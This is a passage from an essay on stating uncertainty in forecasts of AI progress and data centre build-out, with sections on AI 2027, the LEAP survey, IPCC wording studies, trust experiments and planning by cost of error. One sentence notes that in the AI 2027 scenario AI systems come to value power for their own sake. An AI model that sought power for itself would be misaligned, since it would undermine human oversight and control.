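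Bernanke's criticism also applies to a band around a forecast of data centre capacity, because the band shows how wrong the forecast might be but not what would make it wrong. However, if a forecaster replaces bands with scenarios that have no probabilities, the forecasts can no longer be scored for calibration.

Sarma and colleagues at RAND recommend relying less on probabilities when using AI forecasts. They advise governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios, then prepare for the scenarios that are plausible, serious and poorly covered by existing plans. Defence planners, for example, prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is. Sarma and colleagues also want planners to set triggers for reconsidering their assumptions, and forecasters to ask how outcomes would change under different policies, which a government can't learn from a single probability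 such as a 20% chance of an event.

Sarma and colleagues write that preparing for harder scenarios often yields tools that also help in easier ones. This reasoning suits contingency plans, which are cheap compared with the disasters they cover. It is less useful to a utility deciding whether to build a power plant, because a plant built for demand that never arrives can leave customers paying for it for decades. The more expensive and irreversible the preparation, the more its planner needs to know how likely the scenario is.

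### How readers misread *AI 2027*

Readers can also mistake an unlabelled scenario for a central forecast. Many took *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, to mean that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues expected AI to overtake people in 2027. The front page encouraged this reading by describing the scenario as "our best guess" about what the impact of superhuman AI might look like.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a launch essay by one of the authors, says that project leader Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working on the story. They left the story in 2027 because he still considered that the most likely single year, and because changing it would have been annoying. The other authors had later medians, so the essay suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a 20% chance of events moving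 that fast or faster.

The most likely year is earlier than the median because the distribution is skewed. AI can't arrive before today, but it could take many decades longer than expected. If the waiting time follows a lognormal distribution, a common skewed curve, then

$$\text{most likely time} = \text{median time} \times e^{-\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma$ measures how uncertain the forecaster is on a logarithmic scale. As an illustration, suppose that in April 2025 a forecaster's most likely time was mid-2027 and their median was mid-2028. This gives a $\sigma$ of about 0.6, and an 80% range from late 2026 to early 2032. The year 2027 is more likely than any other, but it has only a 24% chance.

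The scenario's detailed events were less likely than its date. In the story, for example, AI systems come to value things such as power for their own sake. Eli Lifland, another author, recalled in the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team gave this outcome a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, because it is so hard to predict exactly what goals an AI system would have. He also argued that detail makes a scenario more useful, though less likely.

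Confusion between the most likely year and the median grew when the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026, it objected that several newspapers had compared the old most likely year, 2027, with newer medians or model results. Kokotajlo's median for AI that at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks had moved from 2028 to December 2030, about two and a half years later. Measuring from 2027 would exaggerate the change by a year. Lifland's median had moved from 2031 to January 2035. The AI Futures Project admitted that it had not reported its old medians very prominently, and it added a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword.

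Some of the newspapers had also treated the default result on the project's website as Kokotajlo's view, although it used Lifland's settings. The result came from setting every model input to its median. This can give a very different date from the median of many simulations, so the result was not a median forecast from either of them.

A forecast is harder to misread when it gives a range of dates with probabilities. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Lifland forecasts when AI could replace an AI project's entire coding staff. His 10th percentile is mid-2027, his median is mid-2032 and his 90th percentile is 2085, so readers can see that he took an early date seriously without expecting it. He also reports the model's median, late 2030, separately from his own, and says he added time mainly for unknown errors in the model and possible shortages of data.

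The dates in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible, a condition that readers could easily overlook. The update also estimates that events were moving about 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which fits the authors' description of that story as a fast scenario.

### How a survey turned votes into probabilities

LEAP, the expert panel that also forecast data centre capacity, shows how hard it is to attach probabilities to scenarios, even when the organisers want them. Its organisers described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

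The experts had predicted shares of votes, not the probability of each scenario. According to the wording quoted in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), they were asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for the general level of AI progress. A predicted vote share can differ from a probability, as when a pollster expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote and is 90% sure that the candidate will win.

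If an expert believes that rapid progress has probability $p$, that a share $a$ of the panel would choose it if it happened, and that a share $b$ would choose it if it didn't, the expected share is

$$\text{share} = pa + (1-p)b$$

An expert who expects a share of 80% if progress is rapid and 15% if it isn't, and who answers 23%, must give rapid progress a 12% chance. An expert who gives the same answer but expects 70% and 0% must give it a 33% chance. Readers can't work out the probability from the answer alone, and some respondents probably misunderstood the question and gave a probability instead.

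The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose rapid progress. The institute sensibly asked about votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas the organisers can count votes and score the forecasts. The question also asked for the best match among three scenarios, so one could win without accurately describing what happened. The institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) describes a later survey that asked panellists when they expected a rapid-progress scenario to arrive.

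Scenarios for the build-out can avoid much of this problem, because capacity and spending are easier to measure than "the general level of AI progress". For example, a forecaster can ask for the probability that US data centre capacity will exceed 150 GW at the end of 2030, and the outcome can be measured without a vote.

### Testing a combined form

A forecaster can combine the two approaches by naming a few scenarios after their causes and giving each a rough probability and a range. In the example below, for US data centre capacity at the end of 2030, the central figures are BloombergNEF's December 2025 forecast (used here to represent a financing squeeze), its July 2026 base case and its estimate from chip sales. The probabilities and the widths of the ranges are invented.

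| Scenario | Probability | Central figure | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders and investors pull back | 25% | 78 GW | 62 to 98 GW |
| Funding holds, but power and construction limit growth | 50% | 118 GW | 94 to 148 GW |
| Funding holds and developers find ways around those limits | 25% | 160 GW | 128 to 200 GW |
| All three combined | 100% | 117 GW | 74 to 170 GW |

The bottom row combines the three lognormal distributions, weighted by their probabilities. A utility that needs one range can use 74 to 170 GW, while a lender can look at what happens if credit tightens.

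The example also shows that the spread between scenarios means little without weights. The range from the lowest central figure to the highest, 78 to 160 GW, contains 73% of the probability here. It would contain 86% if the middle scenario had an 80% chance and the others 10% each, and 59% if the middle scenario had a 20% chance and the others 40% each.

Rough probabilities are good enough for many purposes. Moving ten percentage points of probability from the highest scenario to the lowest changes the combined range to 71–159 GW and the median to 109 GW. That is a small change for a range about 90 GW wide, so a forecaster needn't spend much time deciding between 25% and 30%. The exact weights matter more to someone who mainly cares about one extreme.

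Naming the causes makes the forecast easier to update and lets readers see why it changed. If developers have secured the money for their planned sites by 2028, for example, the forecaster can rule out a financing squeeze. With the relative weights of the other two scenarios unchanged, the combined range becomes 98 to 177 GW, with a median of 129 GW.

Forecasters who give scenarios with probabilities have to define the cause of each scenario in advance. For example, "investors pull back" could mean that the largest cloud companies cut their combined capex for two quarters in a row before the end of 2028. A rule like this lets someone score the scenario probabilities, the capacity range for the scenario that happened, and the combined range across all scenarios. Without it, a forecaster could look at the final capacity and choose the scenario that fits it best.

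Three scenarios with probabilities can overlap and can leave out causes. Financing problems and power shortages can happen together, so the forecaster must decide which scenario covers both. A war or a ban on new data centres would fit none of the three. If the forecaster omits such events, the probabilities add up to 100% only on the assumption that nothing else happens. Adding a fourth category for other causes, with a small probability and a very wide range, would be more honest. A dozen scenarios would cover more causes, but the forecaster would have little evidence for most of the probabilities.

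Publishing the probability of each scenario can also expose overconfidence. Suppose SemiAnalysis had based its forecast of AI accelerator spending in 2030 on two scenarios, $1.6 trillion with plentiful funding and $0.8 trillion with scarce funding (invented figures). Its earlier forecast of $1.53 trillion would have implied a 91% chance of plentiful funding, and the $923 billion it published 11 days later would have implied 15%. A forecaster who saw the 91% written down might have asked whether the evidence justified it.

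## What form should a stated range take, and for whom?

Even a well-calibrated range can mislead people who misread it or act on the wrong part of it. Researchers have tested how people read statements of uncertainty, mostly about climate change, unemployment and COVID-19, and their results support using numbers rather than words. The number a reader should act on depends on the consequences they would face if it were wrong.

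### How people read "likely"

The IPCC officially defines its verbal terms as probability ranges. "Likely", for example, means above 66%, and "very likely" means above 90%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the terms that way. They showed 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and asked what probability its authors had in mind. One group saw only the sentences, a second could also look up the official definitions, and two more saw a numerical range beside each term.

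When sentences expressed probabilities only in words, 53% of participants' best estimates fell outside the official ranges, and the errors were too close to 50%. A quarter of participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Putting numbers beside the words cut that 53% share to 41% and lowered the median estimate for "very unlikely", which officially means below 10%, from 33% to 17%. Definitions in a separate table helped only slightly.

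*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a later survey with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people again read the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that 27% of people read the terms as intended, or 40% when the numbers appeared with them. Budescu thinks this is partly because the IPCC's ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are much narrower than what people ordinarily mean by those words.

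Organisations also define the same word differently. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66% to 100% for the IPCC, 66% to 90% for the European Food Safety Authority and 60% to 90% for NATO. Forecasters could avoid the problem by giving only the numbers. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes an experiment in which 1,202 people read a made-up intelligence assessment. Their interpretations matched the intended meaning significantly better when they saw numerical ranges, with or without words, than when they saw words alone.

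Epoch AI's statement that very large training runs "will likely be feasible" by 2030 would be clearer as "we think there is a 75% to 85% chance" (the range is invented for illustration).

### Do ranges cost a forecaster trust?

Some forecasters avoid ranges because they fear looking incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments that tested this fear with 4,249 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw a single estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.5 with the single estimate, 4.3 with the range and 3.5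 with the vague sentence. Only the vague sentence reduced trust by a statistically significant amount.

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with COVID-19 statistics, first in 12 countries and then in the United Kingdom. This table shows the change in trust in the number, in standard deviations, compared with a single estimate.

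| Experiment | People | Numerical range | Vague statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| van der Bles and colleagues, four experiments combined | 4,249 | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | 10,519 | −0.11 | −0.19 |
| Kerr and colleagues, United Kingdom | 2,309 | +0.07 (not significant) | −0.25 |

In all three cases, adding a range did not significantly change trust in the people who produced the number. Van der Bles and colleagues also ran a test on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about a live article. Adding a range to the unemployment rate did not significantly change trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

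The vague sentence didn't indicate how large the uncertainty was, so the experiments don't show that words are worse than numbers when both give the same information. Some loss of trust is also reasonable, because someone who had assumed that 1,484,000 was exact should rely on it less after learning that it isn't. Small average effects can also hide opposite reactions. In earlier studies covered by *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 25% to 49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

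Most of these experiments concerned present facts, which people may judge differently from forecasts. Kerr and colleagues' UK study tested this most directly. Some participants read about average daily deaths in the past week, and others about expected deaths in the coming week. The effect of a range on trust did not differ significantly between the two groups. The forecast range was wide, at 371 to 1,081 deaths around an estimate of 591, but the forecast covered only one week. Kerr and colleagues cite another COVID-19 study in which a range for future deaths lowered people's trust in scientists.

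One study used a prediction closer to a long-range forecast, that of sea level rise over the next century. Stanford News' *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019) reports that 1,174 American adults read either a single most likely figure or a figure with best and worst cases. Adding the best and worst cases raised the share with high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points. But when the text also warned that storm surges could make the effects worse in unpredictable ways, the share was 4.9 points lower than with the single figure.

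A build-out forecaster who admits that a range leaves out wars or bans on new data centres may lose some trust. They should admit it anyway, because readers should trust a forecast only as much as it deserves. Giving a rough probability for the omitted events would probably reduce trust less than a vague warning would.

Readers may pay little attention to how wide a range is. In the second experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, halving or doubling the width did not significantly change how uncertain people thought the number was. A comparison can help, such as noting that the top of a range is more than three times today's capacity. Grid planners and lenders probably understand ranges better than the general public. *Communicating uncertainty in seasonal and interannual climate forecasts in Europe*, a small survey of people interested in using such forecasts, found relatively high tolerance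 for uncertainty and false alarms.

### Median, mean or most likely value?

Forecasts of fast growth are usually skewed, with more room for error above the central figure than below it. As with the dates in *AI 2027*, the most likely value (the mode) is then lower than the median. The mean is higher. In a lognormal distribution with a spread of $\sigma$ in natural logarithms,

$$\text{mean} = \text{median} \times e^{\sigma^2/2}$$

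For a forecast of US data centre capacity with a median of 118 GW and an 80% range of about 80 to 175 GW, the mode is 108 GW and the mean is 124 GW. The choice between mode, median and mean matters much more for training compute. In the earlier illustration of growth over four years, the median was 625× and the 80% range was 120× to 3,300×. The mean was about 1,400× and the mode was about 120×, so a forecaster who reported the "most likely" growth would give a figure that compute had a 90% chance of exceeding.

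The mode also depends on the scale. On a logarithmic scale it equals the median, so the same forecast has a "most likely" growth of either 120× or 625×. The median is the same on both scales, which makes it the best default. The mean is better for totals. An investor who wants the expected total revenue of ten companies can add their means, but adding their medians usually gives too low a figure. However, the mean depends heavily on the extreme upper end of the distribution, where forecasters have the least evidence.

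### Axes, levels and dates

The median of the 120× to 3,300× range is in the middle of the range on a logarithmic axis, but on a linear axis 84% of the range is above it. A logarithmic axis makes it easier to see whether growth is steady, but it can make a forecast look too precise. On a chart covering ten orders of magnitude, this 27-fold range takes up only about a seventh of the height.

An ordinary axis is usually better for gigawatts and dollars, because readers have to build or pay for the absolute amount. This is a judgement about what readers need, since none of the experiments above compared the two kinds of axis. On either kind of axis, the forecaster should print the numbers at both ends of the range.

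A forecaster can give a range of levels for a fixed date or a range of dates for a fixed level. The two can differ greatly in how precise they look:

$$\text{error in years} = \frac{\ln(\text{error factor})}{\ln(\text{yearly growth factor})}$$

If a forecast of a quantity's level is wrong by a factor of 1.5, the forecast date for reaching a given level is wrong by about three months when the quantity grows 5× a year, as training compute does. The date is wrong by two and a half years when the quantity grows 1.17× a year, as the electricity used by all data centres does. A utility that needs enough power plants for 2031 should ask for levels in that year. A regulator who wants to know when training runs will pass a threshold should ask for dates, along with the chance that it won't happen within the forecast period.

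### Confidence in the method

A range can leave out doubts about the method behind it. EPRI's forecast of 4 to 16 GW, for example, covered uncertainty in three growth rates but not the possibility that growth would slow. A forecaster can state such doubts separately. *Uncertain About Uncertainty* (Padilla, Powell and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people take them into account.

In each of two experiments, 90 online participants saw forecasts of night temperatures in Peru and decided whether to send blankets to protect alpacas. Sending blankets cost $1,000 from a virtual budget, and failing to send them before a freeze cost $6,000. Each forecast showed the possible temperatures as a stack of dots, each representing an equal share of the probability. In the second part, participants also saw a line of text giving the forecasters' confidence in the forecast as high, medium or low.

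People sent blankets more readily when the stated confidence was lower. In the first experiment, participants took too many risks when forecasts had no confidence statement, and were too cautious when the stated confidence was low. Everyone saw the forecasts without a statement first, so practice may explain part of that change. It can't explain the differences between high, medium and low confidence, because those levels appeared in random order.

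A planner can't tell from the words "low confidence" how much to widen a range. If a forecaster can estimate how far the method might be wrong, they should include that error in the range and say they have done so, because readers may otherwise allow for it twice. A separate statement of confidence is more useful for doubts the forecaster can't quantify.

### Which number depends on the cost of error

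The best choice in the alpaca experiment was to send blankets whenever the chance of a freeze was above one in six ($1,000 divided by $6,000). Someone who followed that rule would often send blankets that nobody needed, because a missed freeze cost so much more.

The same reasoning applies to power plants and data centres. Suppose a planner is considering one more gigawatt. If demand exceeds the plan, the extra gigawatt avoids the cost of a shortage, but otherwise it costs money and is not needed. The planner should keep adding capacity until the two expected costs are equal, which happens at this percentile of the forecast:

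$$\text{percentile} = \frac{\text{shortage cost}}{\text{shortage cost} + \text{excess cost}}$$

A planner should use the 75th percentile if being 1 GW short costs three times as much as having 1 GW too much. That is about 145 GW in an illustrative forecast with 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of 80, 118 and 175 GW. A lender who loses three times as much on an empty building as on a missed opportunity should use the 25th percentile, about 96 GW.

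| Shortage cost compared with excess cost | Percentile | Capacity to plan for |
|---|---|---|
| One-ninth | 10th | 80 GW |
| One-third | 25th | 96 GW |
| Equal | 50th | 118 GW |
| Three times | 75th | 145 GW |
| Nine times | 90th | 175 GW |

The planner's and lender's figures differ by 49 GW even though both believe the same forecast. For the planner, using 145 GW instead of the median lowers the expected cost of errors by about a fifth. The planner doesn't need an exact cost ratio, since raising it from three to four increases the figure only to 153 GW. Doubling the forecast's width on a logarithmic scale would have a larger effect, raising the 75th percentile to about 179 GW.

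A planner who builds for the 75th percentile of a well-calibrated forecast will build too much three times out of four, so frequent overbuilding doesn't prove that the forecasts were biased. But the forecaster should publish the whole distribution and let users choose their own safety margin. If the forecaster published 145 GW as a best guess when it already included a 23% margin, a planner who added another 23% would build for 178 GW.

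The rule assumes that costs rise in proportion to the error. They can rise faster, because a large shortage can cause blackouts and a large excess can bankrupt the company that built it. Take-or-pay contracts also change the costs, because they make a data centre pay for the power it reserved even if it doesn't use it. If such contracts halved the cost of excess capacity to a utility's other customers, the ratio of shortage cost to excess cost would rise from three to six, and the planner would build for about 164 GW.

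### The Washington nuclear plants

The Washington Public Power Supply System is a famous example of how much overforecasting can cost. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact*, electricity demand in the Pacific Northwest had grown 7% a year for 20 years. Forecasters in the late 1960s and early 1970s expected that growth to continue, which would have doubled demand in about ten years. The agency began building five nuclear plants, financed partly with bonds.

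The energy shocks of the mid-1970s broke the trend, and the agency finished only one of the plants. In July 1983 it announced that it could not repay $2.25 billion in bonds, the largest public bond failure in US history. The bonds lost nearly 90% of their value, and some customers still pay for reactors that never produced electricity.

A range based only on past variation might not have helped, because 20 years of steady growth would have made it narrow. Building the plants in stages would have limited the loss, since the agency could have stopped when demand slowed. Underforecasting can also do harm. In August 2020, demand in California exceeded planning targets during a heat wave, and nearly half a million people lost power over two days.

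Like Lempert and colleagues, the article recommends testing plans against many possible futures. It suggests that a new power plant might be a safe bet if seven of nine scenarios show a need for it, but the other two scenarios could together be more likely than the seven.

### A range for the American Southeast

In *Determining Probabilistic Outcomes for Data Center Load Growth in the Southeast*, Manickaraj, Baek and colleagues offer an alternative to the single-number plans of utilities in Alabama, Georgia and the Carolinas. They started from 4.3 GW of data centre demand in 2025 and simulated 100,000 futures. Each simulation drew one of 15 published growth rates for the years to 2030 and another for 2030 to 2035.

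The middle 75% of the simulations gave 6.7 to 11.0 GW in 2031. The utilities' plans implied about 14.3 GW, which only 218 simulations exceeded. The researchers therefore put the chance of demand above that level at about 0.2%. In a second version with faster efficiency gains, 13 simulations exceeded that level.

Users can take different numbers from these results. A planner for whom shortages cost three times as much as excess can use the 75th percentile for 2031, which is 9.5 GW. Someone more interested in timing can see that demand reaches 8.2 GW between 2028 and 2035 in the middle 75% of simulations, with a one-in-eight chance that it does so after 2035.

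The 0.2% is much less reliable. It measures how often combinations of published growth rates exceed the utilities' figure, and most of those rates describe the whole world or United States. A region that attracts a growing share of data centres could grow faster than any of these rates imply. The simulation also gives every published rate the same weight, including four from different IEA scenarios.

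Small changes in when growth slows also matter a lot. The published percentiles show growth slowing after 2029, although the study describes the faster rates as lasting until 2030. With one more year at the faster rates, every simulation that drew the highest rate, 27% a year, would exceed 14.3 GW by 2031, raising the chance of exceeding that level from 0.2% to about 7%. Under the cost rule, planning for 14.3 GW would then make sense if shortages cost about 13 times as much as excess, rather than about 460 times.

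The starting point is also uncertain. Utility filings suggest that demand was already between 5.1 and 6.7 GW. If it was 6.7 GW, the same 10 GW of growth would bring the utilities' plans to 16.7 GW, which would fall within the new simulated range of 10.4 to 17.1 GW. The study gives good reason to ask the utilities why they expect faster growth than most national forecasts do, but it doesn't show that their plans have only a one-in-500 chance of being needed.

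### Revising in public

Forecasters have to revise their ranges as evidence arrives and show readers what changed and why. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is a good model, although it forecasts AI capabilities instead of the build-out. It gives old and new forecasts side by side and announces a tentative plan for quarterly updates. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

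The update also lists reasons, which lets readers separate new data from new judgements. Newly tested models had continued a fast trend in time horizon, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also cut the time horizon he thought such an AI would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On a simple exponential trend, cutting the requirement to a third removes 1.6 doublings, or six to nine months, so this change of judgement may explain a third to a half of the revision.

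Old versions of a forecast should stay available with their dates. The AI Futures Project has published a log of Kokotajlo's past medians with a source for each one. It shows his median moving from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025. Without such a log, readers have to rely on the forecaster's memory. A regular publication schedule also makes it harder to publish only when the news is favourable, although schedules can slip. The AI Futures Project, for example, labelled one update "Q2.5" and published it in mid-August.

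Forecasters can also name the indicators that would change their minds. The AI Futures Project uses the detailed predictions in *AI 2027* this way. In its first-quarter update, the project calculated that AI could replace software engineers in 2028 if events continued at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

A build-out forecaster could do the same for financing. Suppose they give a 25% chance to a financing squeeze, and choose as their indicator a fall in the largest cloud companies' combined capex for two quarters in a row by the end of 2027. They think this has a 60% chance of happening if there is a squeeze and a 5% chance if there isn't (all invented figures). If capex falls, the probability of a squeeze should rise to

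$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.60}{0.25 \times 0.60 + 0.75 \times 0.05} = 80\%$$

If capex doesn't fall, the probability should drop to about 12%. Publishing both figures in advance would make it harder for the forecaster to explain away a fall in capex, or to keep giving the same odds of a squeeze after two years without one.
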